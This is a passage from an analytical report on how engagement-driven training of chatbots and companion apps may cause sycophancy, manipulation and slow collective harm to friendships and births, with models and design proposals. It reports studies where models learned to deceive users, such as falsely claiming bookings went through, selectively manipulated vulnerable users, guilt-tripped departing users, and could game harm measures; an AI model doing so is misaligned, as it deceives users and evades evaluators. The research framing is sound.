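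In practice, selection of this kind is much weaker than training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model many times, whereas OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The company made more than five choices, though, because each update combined many smaller changes that it had tested separately. How far those choices favoured engagement depends on how much weight OpenAI gave return visits in each one.

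### Experiments with user feedback

The GPT-4o update made ChatGPT more agreeable with users in general. Training on user feedback could also teach a model to treat some people differently. In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models on ratings from simulated users in situations such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings, for instance by falsely claiming that a booking had gone through. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

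Averages can hide such behaviour. If a model behaves badly with 2% of users, someone who reads one conversation from each of 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of seeing none of the affected users (0.98⁵⁰). Williams and colleagues also tried filtering out bad answers during training. This helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

The experiments show what can happen when user ratings dominate training, but they can't show how often it happens in products. Other language models simulated the users, and the trained models were far weaker than today's. Commercial developers also combine user feedback with other signals, as OpenAI did.

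More recent evidence shows that sycophancy persists, especially on personal subjects. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog in May 2026, Anthropic reports sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It was less common on other subjects. The figure for relationships is the most relevant to this report, because advice about a partner or friend can affect whether the user stays in touch with them. It does not show that the model singled out vulnerable users, or that anyone trained it to increase engagement.

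Some chatbot habits look more directly like attempts to prolong a conversation. In March 2026, OpenAI reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…", in one of ChatGPT's models, according to its *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI did not explain in the notes where the habit came from. Training on approval could have produced it, but so could imitation of the many web pages written this way.

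### When users say goodbye

A goodbye is a useful test because it shows that the user wants to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and two co-authors examined 1,200 farewells across six popular companion apps. About 37% of the apps' replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, though an early version of the paper put the share at 43%. Some replies made users feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something they would miss. Others ignored the goodbye or role-played the character physically holding the user back.

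The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. The manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though from a low baseline, because people normally send very few messages after saying goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that relied on them might lose customers for the sake of a few extra minutes of use.

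The audit does not show why the apps behave this way. Some companies have certainly pursued engagement. Knox and colleagues note, for example, that the developers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement. Knox and colleagues also list training data as another possible cause. Novels and films often show lovers begging each other not to go, so a model playing a devoted girlfriend could pick up this behaviour without any reward for longer conversations. One of the six apps, the wellbeing app Flourish, used none of these tactics, so a companion product can do without them.

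### What companies gain from engagement

How much a company gains from extra use depends on how it charges. With advertising, a company profits from another message if the advertisements shown with it earn more than the answer costs to compute. If customers instead pay for the amount of text a model processes, longer conversations increase revenue. Anderson and colleagues argue that such pricing and retention targets reward continued use even when less would be better for the user.

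A company that sells subscriptions, by contrast, has more reason to care about whether people keep coming back than about how long they stay. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each message costs the company one cent. Someone who sends 300 messages costs it $3, while someone who sends 1,500 costs it $15, so the company makes more from the lighter user if both renew. A chatbot that people consult briefly every day would suit such a company well, and Zhao and colleagues' experiment suggests that brief requests for help may be enough to displace some human contact.

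High engagement does not guarantee a profit. In the same example, a subscriber who sent 2,500 messages would cost the company $25, more than the subscription brings in. Character.AI's users often spend long periods talking to its characters, and investors valued the company at about $1 billion in 2023. But in August 2024 its founders went back to Google, which licensed its technology. The deal is only limited evidence about the business model, because the founders may have had other reasons to leave. It also doesn't show that the pressure to hold attention is weak, since a company that is losing money on popular characters may try harder to keep its users and find ways to charge them.

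### What developers say they optimise for

OpenAI denies that it tries to hold people's attention. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But in the same statement, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a form of engagement, and they would count as a success even if a user came back because he could no longer write to his sister without help.

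OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that sets out how its models should behave, forbids them to pursue any goal not set by the document or their instructions, and lists revenue as an example. In one of its sample conversations, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the approved answer is that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this section of the Spec as a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", which means someone has to decide which time is beneficial.

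Since October 2025, the Model Spec has also had a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can't override it, so in principle it applies to companion apps made by other companies. OpenAI's latest revision, in August 2026, added guidance on how models should relate to teenagers.

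In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic similarly says that Claude should not flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance on itself. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because they add something to their lives. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and wants Claude to care that people who turn to it for emotional support have other sources of support too.

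These documents describe what the companies intend. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and Anthropic's figures on relationship advice show a similar gap. A rule about a model's goals also does not determine how a company chooses between models. OpenAI could choose a version of ChatGPT because people came back to it most, even if that version had no goal of keeping them talking.

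### What outside evidence would confirm it

The most direct evidence of whether an AI system is optimised for engagement would be its reward signals, their weights and the measures that decide each release. An outside auditor could examine these in confidence. Finding return visits among the measures would prove little, because people also return to products that help them. The company's choice of what to release is more informative when the measures favour different versions, for example when one version of a chatbot solves more of its users' problems and another brings more people back.

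After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. An auditor could ask for every version since then that users liked but testers objected to, and count how many the company released. OpenAI also said it would keep adjusting when and how its break reminders appear, and its records should show whether it kept the designs that led more people to stop or the ones that led more to carry on.

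*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's published tests of how well its models follow the rules. The tests use a few examples for each rule, so they could easily miss a habit that appears only with certain users or after weeks of conversation. Researchers outside the company could repeat the farewell audit on every new version of the main assistants, using long conversations and many kinds of user. If pleas to stay became more common from one version to the next, that would be a reason to doubt OpenAI's stated policy, though only its internal records could show whether the company had selected for them.

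## How can a population be harmed when each user is satisfied?

People could be satisfied with every chatbot conversation while their society ends up with fewer couples and fewer children. The loss from each conversation may be too small to notice, or it may come years later. It may fall on people who don't use AI, or users may come to want less from other people. A small or delayed loss would only make the harm hard to see. Effects on non-users and changes in what users want are a more serious problem for anyone who relies on user ratings, because they would make satisfaction a poor guide to whether people are better off.

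### One birth in 1.25 million conversations

Take a woman with an 8% chance of giving birth in a given year, and assume that a year of using AI lowers that chance by 1% of its value, to 7.92%. If she has 1,000 conversations with AI that year and each contributes equally, the loss per conversation is

0.08 × 0.01 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0000008

This is one fewer birth for every 1.25 million conversations. Neither she nor a rater comparing two answers could notice it, and a safety rule that blocked every answer with a noticeable risk would let all 1,000 conversations through. But 10 million such women would have 792,000 children a year instead of 800,000. This is an aggregate harm, meaning one that is too small to see in a single interaction or user but becomes large across a population or over years.

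The 1% figure is invented, and a benefit of the same size would be just as hard to see in a single conversation. A chatbot that raised births by 1% would add 0.0000008 births per conversation.

The loss may also be spread unevenly across conversations. One in which a chatbot talks a woman out of a second date might matter more than the other 999 together. A reviewer would see only ordinary advice, because nobody knows which second dates would lead to children.

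### Waiting for the birth records

People usually meet a partner some years before they have a child together. Assume that each year of AI use lowers births by 0.1% in each of ten later years, starting three years on. If use begins in year 0 and then stays constant, the fall in births in year T is

0.1% × (T − 2), for T from 3 to 12

After that it stays at 1%. If year 0 is 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, births in 2026 are down by only 0.1%, and the full effect does not appear until 2035. Normal birth figures today are therefore only weak evidence that AI is harmless, though they are no evidence that it does harm.

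By 2035, companies will have long since replaced the models people used in 2023. Rents, jobs and attitudes will have changed too, so even a clear fall in births would be hard to trace to those models.

### When friends stay at home

In the tipping model that Hudson and Moscoso Boedo use for teenagers and phones, each person spends their free time either with friends in person or on the phone, and either choice is worth more when others make it too. If m is the share of people on their phones, the payoffs are

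in person: α(1 − m) + θ

on the phone: β + δm − p

Here α is the value of having everyone else there in person, and θ is the individual's own taste for meeting in person. The phone is worth β by itself and up to δ more when others are on it, and p is its price. Someone chooses the phone if it pays at least as much as meeting in person, which means that

θ ≤ β − p − α + (α + δ)m

For illustration, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo set α = 1, β = 1.5 and δ = 2, so the condition becomes θ ≤ 0.5 − p + 3m. They give tastes a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, with a scale of 0.30. If it is centred on zero, the share of people whose taste falls below a value x is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x/0.3)). The group can settle only where the share of people on phones equals the share who want to be there:

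m = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(0.5 − p + 3m)/0.3))

Solving for the price gives

p = 0.5 + 3m − 0.3 × ln(m ÷ (1 − m))

At some prices, three values of m satisfy this equation. The lowest and highest are stable, and the middle one is a tipping point. If the share on phones is above the tipping point, it rises to the highest value, and if it is below, it falls to the lowest.

| Price | Low stable share on phones | Tipping point | High stable share on phones |
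|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.1% | none | none |
| 2.5 | 0.1% | 81% | 94% |
| 2.0 | 0.7% | 50% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 | 6% | 19% | 99.9% |
| 1.4 | none | none | 99.9% |

Between prices of about 1.46 and 2.54, two identical groups can therefore behave in opposite ways, depending only on their history.

As the price falls slowly from 2.6, more people move to the phone. Each one makes the phone more attractive and leaves fewer people to meet, which leads on average 10 × m × (1 − m) others to follow, where m is the share already on phones. When 6% are on phones, that is about 0.6 of a person, so the chain soon dies out. At 11.3%, each new user brings in one more on average. Just below a price of 1.46, the share on phones jumps from about 11% to nearly 100%. This is called tipping, when a small change in conditions suddenly moves a whole group from one stable pattern of behaviour to another. Raising the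 price back to 2.0 does not reverse the jump, because people start meeting in person again only when the price goes above 2.54.

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo assume that the chance of conception is proportional to 1 − m, the share of people meeting in person. With the example's numbers, the jump would nearly end teenage conceptions, but American teenagers' face-to-face socialising fell by 44% between 2003 and 2019. The example shows how tipping works, but its numbers are not estimates of what happened.

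They date the real tipping point to 2006–2007, shortly after mobile phone ownership among American teenagers passed 50%. Ownership rose from 45% in November 2004 to 63% in autumn 2006. But 50% has no special significance in the model, and many successful products spread that fast without causing a tipping point in social life.

It is also unclear whether AI companions could tip a group in this way. Two stable states can exist only if the ratio (α + δ) ÷ (4 × scale) is greater than 1. For the phone, the ratio is 2.5. But a companion may be just as good when none of your friends has one, in which case δ is zero, the ratio is 0.83, and use would rise smoothly as the price fell. Even then, when half the group had withdrawn, one more person's withdrawal would lead about 0.83 others to withdraw, then 0.83 times as many again, and so on, until about five had followed. Tipping would still be possible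 in groups whose members depend more on each other's company or have more similar tastes.

### What a trial of single users would find

Suppose a researcher takes phones away from a few randomly chosen people after the jump. A participant with average tastes loses a phone worth about 2.0 and gains time in person, which was worth 0.89 before the jump but is now worth almost nothing because nearly everyone else is still on the phone. The trial would show that people value their phones and that removing them does not bring back a social life. Both findings would be correct for someone who gives up their phone alone, but they would not show what would happen if everyone did.

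Even a trial of the whole group might not show that people regret the change. At a price just below 1.46, about 98% of people are better off after the jump by their own payoffs, which don't count any births that no longer happen. Whether the change is harmful then depends on whether those births matter for some other reason. At a price of 2.5, however, 94% of people are on their phones, although about 60% would be better off if everyone met in person.

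The largest trial of individual withdrawal from social media recruited about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users before the 2020 American election and paid some of them to stop for six weeks. Reason's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (2025) emphasises how little this did. Leaving Instagram improved people's emotional state by about 0.04 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. As in the earlier Facebook experiment, participants' friends mostly kept using the platform, so the small effect doesn't necessarily mean that Instagram does little harm.

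Direct evidence shows that losing a product alone affects people differently from losing it when everyone else does too. In January 2025, when a US ban on TikTok looked likely, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues asked 900 young TikTok users how much they would have to be paid to give up another app (*Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, 2025). If only they lost TikTok, about as many users valued Snapchat less as valued it more. If everyone lost TikTok, the share who valued Snapchat more was 15 percentage points larger than the share who valued it less. A trial that took TikTok away from single users would not have shown that Snapchat could replace it.

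The same paper includes evidence that quitting together may have a limited effect. More than 800 students at the University of Chicago jointly limited their use of TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they cut, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps. There was no control group, so some of that increase may have had another cause.

### Products that users wish nobody had

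Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested whether people use social media they wish did not exist. They asked American college students how much they would want to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, first if they left alone and then if the researchers asked other students at their university to leave too. They then asked how much students would pay, or want to be paid, to have every participating student leave, including themselves. The researchers told students that their answers could have real financial consequences.

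| Answers from current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted if others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who put a negative value on the platform's existence | 60% | 46% |
| Share who would prefer a world without it | 33% | 57% |

The average user therefore wanted to be paid to leave by themselves but would have paid for everyone to leave. The median Instagram user, however, still wanted about $10 to accept everyone leaving. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok mentioned a fear of missing out when explaining why they stayed. Students valued the existence of navigation apps, and only 5% preferred a world without them, so a general dislike of technology does not explain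 the answers about social media.

There are several objections, many of which Bursztyn and colleagues raise themselves:

- No joint exit ever took place. It required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at 45% on average. Their answers are predictions about an experience they never had.
- Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% would prefer a world without it. Including them lowers the share for all Instagram users from 57% to about 47% (0.46 × 57 + 0.54 × 39).
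- The two ways of asking disagree about which platform is worse. TikTok has more users who put a negative value on it, while Instagram has more who would prefer a world without it.
- Students are unusual users. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, accept that the size of the effect probably differs in other groups.

The experiment is good evidence that a large minority of these students felt trapped, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

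It also suggests a different kind of trap from the one in the phone model. Most users still wanted to be paid to leave even if their fellow students were leaving too, so a campus that quit together would probably start using the product again. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by using the product whatever others do, but all would be better off if nobody used it. In the phone model, a group that returned to meeting in person could keep doing so.

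Demand for AI shows a similar pattern in at least one setting. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked parents what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their teenager's education. Parents offered over 60% more if 80% of other teenagers used AI than if 20% did. Some parents also read about an experiment in which unrestricted use of AI lowered later test scores. Of these parents, 57% would have preferred that no students could use AI, compared with 44% of the others, but they offered just as much for the subscription as the others did. Schoolwork is a special case because students are ranked against each other, and people have less reason to compete over AI companions.

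### Using up shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models another way that sensible individual uses of AI can deplete something people share. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case at hand. People who work out their own case also add a little to everyone's general knowledge, but gain nothing from that contribution. If AI gives them accurate advice about their case, they make less effort, so less new general knowledge builds up. Once the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge can disappear. Even excellent personal advice is then useless, because the model assumes it has no value without general knowledge.

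The collapse can happen only if effort is extremely sensitive to its reward. The cost of effort e in the model is e^α ÷ α, and general knowledge can fall to zero only if α is below 1.25. At that value, halving the reward would cut effort to roughly a sixteenth. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that some general knowledge survives if AI can produce it without human effort. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, and argues that including older people would change the model's results on stability.

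The closest parallel in social life is the help people stop asking their friends for once they have AI. But friendships have many other sources, so they won't necessarily collapse just because people ask each other for less advice.

### When people's wishes change

Satisfaction depends on what people expect as well as on what they have. Imagine that a man's time with friends falls from 10 hours a week to 6, and that his expectations move halfway towards his actual situation each year. After t years, he has

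4 × 0.5^t

fewer hours with friends than he expects. The gap is four hours at first but only half an hour after three years. A survey would then find him nearly content, although he still sees his friends 40% less than he used to. He may have adapted happily, or he may have forgotten what he enjoyed about their company, and his rating can't show which.

A preference for AI can grow even among people who first wanted a human. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a human or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, including those who had asked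 for a human. The human was a stranger, though, and the experiments measured only what people said they would choose in future.

Longer use may also change what people use a chatbot for. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots at the second survey, the number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. This comparison leaves out people who had stopped using chatbots.

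People can want more of something without being more satisfied by it. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's feeling of being understood by their chatbot fell by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale, while their sadness when conversations ended rose by 1.9 points a week.

If AI changes what people want, it is also unclear which of their wishes should count. Suppose a woman values an evening with friends at 8 and an evening with a chatbot at 5, and a year later values them at 5 and 7. Swapping an evening with friends for one with the chatbot is a loss of 3 by her earlier values and a gain of 2 by her later ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward an AI system for changing them. It compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for change and finds that each either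 permits unwanted influence or is too cautious.

### The sceptical reply

A sceptic can answer that people could make the same accusation against anything they enjoy. Novels and gardening also take up evenings, and nobody can prove that they have no effect on births. If the theory is compatible with harmless-looking conversations, normal birth figures and happy users, no evidence available today could count against it. This objection succeeds against anyone who argues only that small losses per user could add up across a population, because that argument shows that a harm could be hidden but gives no reason to believe that it exists.

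The sceptic can add that adults know their own lives better than researchers do, so their choices are evidence of what is good for them. According to *What is Generative AI Worth?*, American adults in March 2026 would have wanted an average of $124.50 to give up AI chatbots for a month, though the median was $11.40. For 115 million users, the average comes to about $172 billion a year.

These are substantial benefits, and anyone who wants to restrict chatbots should have to show that the harm outweighs them. But the figures measure how much people would want to be paid to give up AI while everyone else keeps it. TikTok users would have wanted $55 to leave on those terms, but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. Chatbots might also be worth less collectively than individually, or more if one person's use also helps others. People's choices are good evidence about their own interests,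 but weaker evidence when much of the effect falls on others or when the product changes what the person choosing wants.

### Observations that would separate the views

The two views make different predictions about people who don't use AI. If AI use deprives other people of company, non-users should see less of their friends once those friends start using it. If users' satisfaction is a good guide to whether the population is harmed, non-users' social lives should hardly change.

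They also differ over what happens when a whole group stops. If part of the harm comes from other people's use, friends who give up AI companions together should gain more contact per person than people who give them up alone. This extra gain might not appear if only some of the group stop. In the phone model at a price of 1.5, more than 81% of people have to be off their phones before the rest follow.

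The group's behaviour after the pause would also help distinguish three cases. People in the kind of trap the phone model describes would stay off the product. People in a prisoner's dilemma would go back to it but still wish that nobody had it, and contented users would go back without regret.

To test for changing wishes, researchers could ask people, before they start using a companion, what they want from the next five years. Later, they could ask the same people to judge their lives by both their old wishes and their new ones. Researchers could also pay some users to stop for several months. If those users came to prefer life without the companion, their earlier satisfaction would have been misleading. If they still missed it as much as on the first day, the result would favour the sceptic.

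A prediction of a delayed effect should include when the effect will appear. Couples form before they have children, so if AI greatly reduces births by keeping people from finding partners, the effect should appear first among people who were young and single when chatbots spread. The prediction will have failed if, by the early 2030s, the heaviest users in that generation and the people around them are finding partners as often as comparable people with little exposure to AI.

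## How could an AI system's objective take slow, collective harm into account?

Developers could add a term for slow harm to the objective they use to train and select AI systems, but nobody yet knows how to calculate it well. In the Google paper *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use "alignment myopia" to mean training on what users like in the moment while neglecting what repeated use does to them. They propose long-horizon alignment, which means training and evaluating AI by its effects over months or years as well as by reactions to single answers.

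A chatbot may keep someone company tonight but, over a year, make ordinary friendships feel like too much work. Users' ratings would reflect the company but not the effect on friendships. Denton and colleagues see similar conflicts in people's thinking, emotional lives and sense of identity. Their account of training is more convincing than their account of the harm. They base their claims about long-term withdrawal and loneliness partly on the trial by Fang and colleagues, in which the assigned kinds of use had no significant effect on the main outcomes.

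Companies that build recommender systems faced this problem earlier. Many moved from ranking content by clicks to ranking it by "long-term value", but Denton and colleagues note that they mostly measured this value, as Pinterest did, by whether people kept using the product. Some platforms have also asked users about their wellbeing, but how to optimise for it is still an open problem.

Denton and colleagues don't settle what a chatbot's developer should measure instead. They accept that diary studies and panels are hard to scale, that other events in people's lives obscure a model's effects, and that results usually arrive after the model is finished. They argue that developers must state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values, but they don't make those choices themselves or propose a formula or weights.

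Anderson and colleagues propose, more specifically, that providers offer at least one mode that aims at long-term wellbeing, which users would switch on themselves. The user would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, and could overrule it at any time. Because the mode is optional, it imposes nothing on anyone, but it can also do little about collective harm. Someone who switches it on gains nothing from it if her friends stay at home with AI companions that lack it.

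A further difficulty is that people's wishes can change as they use AI. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, write that a long relationship with an AI can also change how a person judges its answers. They call it "social reward hacking" when a system uses social cues, such as flattery, to shape people's wishes and judgements in ways that raise the system's short-term reward but harm their long-term wellbeing. This can happen without anyone intending it.

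### Putting a weight on slow harm

In its general form, an objective that includes slow harm is to maximise

B − λH

B is the total benefit to users, H is the estimated total harm, and λ is the amount of benefit worth giving up to avoid one unit of harm. Leaving H out of the objective has the same effect as setting λ to zero.

The previous section's invented example had one fewer birth for every 1.25 million conversations. Suppose the parents wanted all of those births. If people have 1,000 conversations with AI a year, the payments American users wanted for giving up chatbots come to about $1.49 per conversation on average and $0.14 for the median user.

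| Value placed on one wanted birth (λ) | Harm per conversation | Worth it at the average value? | Worth it at the median value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $0.08 | Yes | Yes |
| $1 million | $0.80 | Yes | No |
| $10 million | $8.00 | No | No |

The verdict depends on the value of λ, which no experiment can determine because it is a judgement about how much a wanted child matters compared with everything else chatbots do for people.

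The harm estimate is just as difficult. A trial would need about 1.8 million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the yearly chance of giving birth from 8% to 7.92%. Developers would also need to know which of a model's behaviours caused the fall, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. If one behaviour accounted for a tenth of the effect, detecting its contribution would take a hundred times as many women, or 180 million in each group. H could also be negative if chatbots helped more people find partners than they kept apart, in which case the formula would reward extra use.

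Developers therefore can't train on births directly. They need a substitute they can measure sooner, and the technical options differ mainly in which substitute they use.

### Rewarding what happens later

One option is to reward the system for answers that lead to good outcomes weeks or months later. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer on any one evening, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. Rating each answer separately would not penalise that delay.

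The cheapest remedy they suggest is to score each answer for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as sympathising without endorsing the user's view. The most expensive is to compare whole conversations by how much people regret the result later. In between, developers could ask some users about the outcome and train a second model to predict it from an unfinished conversation. Each reply would then earn the change in the prediction:

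reward for a reply = prediction after it − prediction before it

Say the predicted chance that a man will later be glad of how he handled things is 0.40. A soothing reply lowers it to 0.37, and then a question about what he wants from her raises it to 0.55. Each reply's reward is the change in that chance, −0.03 for the first and +0.18 for the second, so the model gets a signal at every turn instead of only after a month. Anderson and colleagues note that this kind of method can help with credit assignment but can't show whether developers chose the right outcome to predict.

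The main danger of a longer horizon is that it gives the system more opportunity to change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* illustrates this with Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would enjoy them if he came to believe them. The first one the system shows him scores −100, and each later one scores +100. Over three steps the total is +100, so a system that plans that far ahead does best by converting him. Similarly, a chatbot rewarded for a man's satisfaction with his social life six months from now could earn that reward by helping him see his friends or by teaching him to expect less of them.

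A short horizon has problems too. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait gets a user's attention now but reduces their trust later, and a system that optimises only one step ahead always chooses it. The right horizon therefore depends on the kind of influence, and a developer may not know in advance which kind a model will learn.

An easier change would be to collect ratings later, or to ask users how helpful the model is instead of how appealing. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots lost most of their early advantage in appeal, and people never rated them as clearly more helpful than cold ones. Training on helpfulness ratings, or on appeal ratings from the twentieth session, would give developers less reason to make a model warm. But neither rating would measure whether users had spent time with other people that month.

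### Penalising changes in what people want

If the danger is that a system reshapes people's wishes, developers can penalise it for doing so. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this on simulated users. Their system scores every item a user picks in three ways and adds up the results:

score = value by current wishes + ν₁ × value by starting wishes + ν₂ × value by "natural" wishes

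The natural wishes are those the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. In the experiments, all three parts had equal weight. If the system turns a viewer who came for cookery videos into a fan of political outrage, an outrage video scores well by her current wishes but badly by the other two, so the system gains less from having changed her.

The table compares a system that optimised only for the next click, one that planned ahead for engagement, and one that planned ahead with the penalty.

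| How the chosen items scored | Next click only | Long-term engagement | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By current wishes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By starting wishes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By natural wishes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The higher total is unsurprising, since the penalised system was trained to raise it. The more informative result is that the penalty reduced engagement by 30% compared with the system that planned ahead without one.

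These users followed rules that the researchers had written, in a setting where manipulation was rewarded. With real people, a developer would have to estimate wishes from behaviour. Carroll and colleagues also tested this approach by training systems on a learned model of the users. For the penalised system, the estimated total was 15.15 and the true total was 15.52. For the unpenalised system, the estimate was 7.17 and the true total was 3.36. The estimates still ranked the two systems correctly, but they were less accurate for the unpenalised system, which needed checking more.

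It is hard to say what chatbot users' natural wishes would be. A random recommender can at least be built for comparison, but random conversation would be useless. Developers could compare users with people randomly kept off the product, but those people would still live among users, so the product could still affect them indirectly. Penalising every departure from someone's starting wishes would be worse, because people have good reasons to change. A woman who wants no children at 19 may want two at 29, and a chatbot that helped her think it through would be penalised for it.

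The penalty would also miss displacement that leaves people's wishes alone, such as a lost phone call about a recipe.

### Limiting lost contact

A more direct approach is to set a limit on displacement. The developer maximises B on condition that D, the measured loss of human contact, stays at or below a limit d. A standard way to do this is to start with some weight λ on lost contact and adjust it after each measurement:

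new λ = old λ + η(D − d), but never below zero

Here η sets the size of each adjustment. If users lose more contact than the limit allows, the weight rises, and the next version of the model is penalised more heavily for the loss. The developer must decide how much human contact people may lose, rather than what weight to give it.

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows how a company could estimate D, although it did not test such a limit. Its result for in-person contact, 0.18 standard deviations, would exceed a limit of 0.10, so λ would increase. Comparing two versions of one assistant would be harder because the difference between them is probably much smaller. Detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations would take about 39,000 people in each group, which is feasible for a company with hundreds of millions of users but not for most universities.

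However, lost contact is an imperfect measure of harm. A man who stops ringing a friend who belittles him may be better off. An average can also hide serious losses. If 5% of users each had four fewer meetings with people a week and everyone else had about 0.2 more, the average would not change.

### Writing the aim down

Developers can also write the aim as a rule, such as encouraging people to keep other sources of support, and reward answers that follow it. A grader, often another model, checks each answer against the rule, so training doesn't have to wait for effects to appear in the user's life. The main developers already have such rules.

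Shi and colleagues propose several such rules for lawmakers and companies to adopt. A chatbot would tell users when a practical conversation had turned into emotional support, and would occasionally suggest that they share the same worry with a friend, relative or professional. The researchers also want to limit how much a chatbot remembers from one emotional conversation to the next, because they expect memory to deepen attachment. The evidence for limiting memory is weak. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants' chatbots a memory of earlier conversations, and over a month this made little difference to most outcomes.

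A model can follow written rules without helping anyone. Asking "Have you talked to a friend about this?" complies with the rule even if the user has no friend to talk to, and people may learn to skip the question. Denton and colleagues add that training on written principles still mostly scores answers in isolation. It would therefore fail to catch the problem if a chatbot gave good advice every night for a year to someone who never acted on it.

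### Changing the product for everyone

With a population-level target, the company would adjust the product and leave individual answers alone. It could change how often the app sends notifications, how long sessions run, or how warm the default voice is, and keep the settings under which groups of people see more of each other.

For example, a company could offer one version of its product at 20 universities and another version at 20 more, then ask students at all 40 a year later how often they meet friends. Because the survey would include students who never use the product, it could detect harm to non-users and some of the effects of friends changing their habits together. None of the other options detects these reliably.

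Product changes can also affect how a relationship with a companion ends. Knox and colleagues point to the Tamagotchi, a digital pet popular in the 1990s. Some versions eventually found a partner and left if their owners looked after them well. A developer who gave a companion a planned and cheerful departure would be giving up engagement on purpose.

Results would come slowly, and changes in rents or a new campus bar could easily hide a small effect. Anderson and colleagues also warn that product features will keep conflicting with a model trained for approval. Shi and colleagues want large platforms to publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use goes with less human contact. Such audits would help spot trouble, but they would measure harm poorly because people who are already lonely are more likely to turn to chatbots.

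### Gaming the measure, and rivals who ignore it

Any measure used as a stand-in for harm can improve while the harm stays the same. Suppose a company has 1,000 users, of whom 900 see friends four times a week and 100 see them once, so the average is 3.7. If the company makes its product unpleasant for lonely people and the 100 leave, the average rises to 4.0, although nobody sees friends more often. The company can prevent this by tracking everyone who was using the product at the start, including those who leave. But a model trained hard to raise the average that users report could still find other ways to do so without reducing the harm, such as persuading people that they had seen friends more often than they had.

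Competition is harder to deal with. Imagine that one company's chatbot causes 30 of every 100 units of harm and that a new objective halves the harm to each of its users. If all the users stay, the total falls to 85. But suppose the users who account for half of the chatbot's harm leave for a rival. If the rival's product harms them as much as the chatbot did before the change, the total is 92.5. If it harms them twice as much, the total is 107.5, which is more than the original 100.

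Some users would probably leave, since many people preferred the sycophantic chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments. Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode optimises for. Disclosure would help people who want a different objective, but it wouldn't restrain a company whose customers like the current one.

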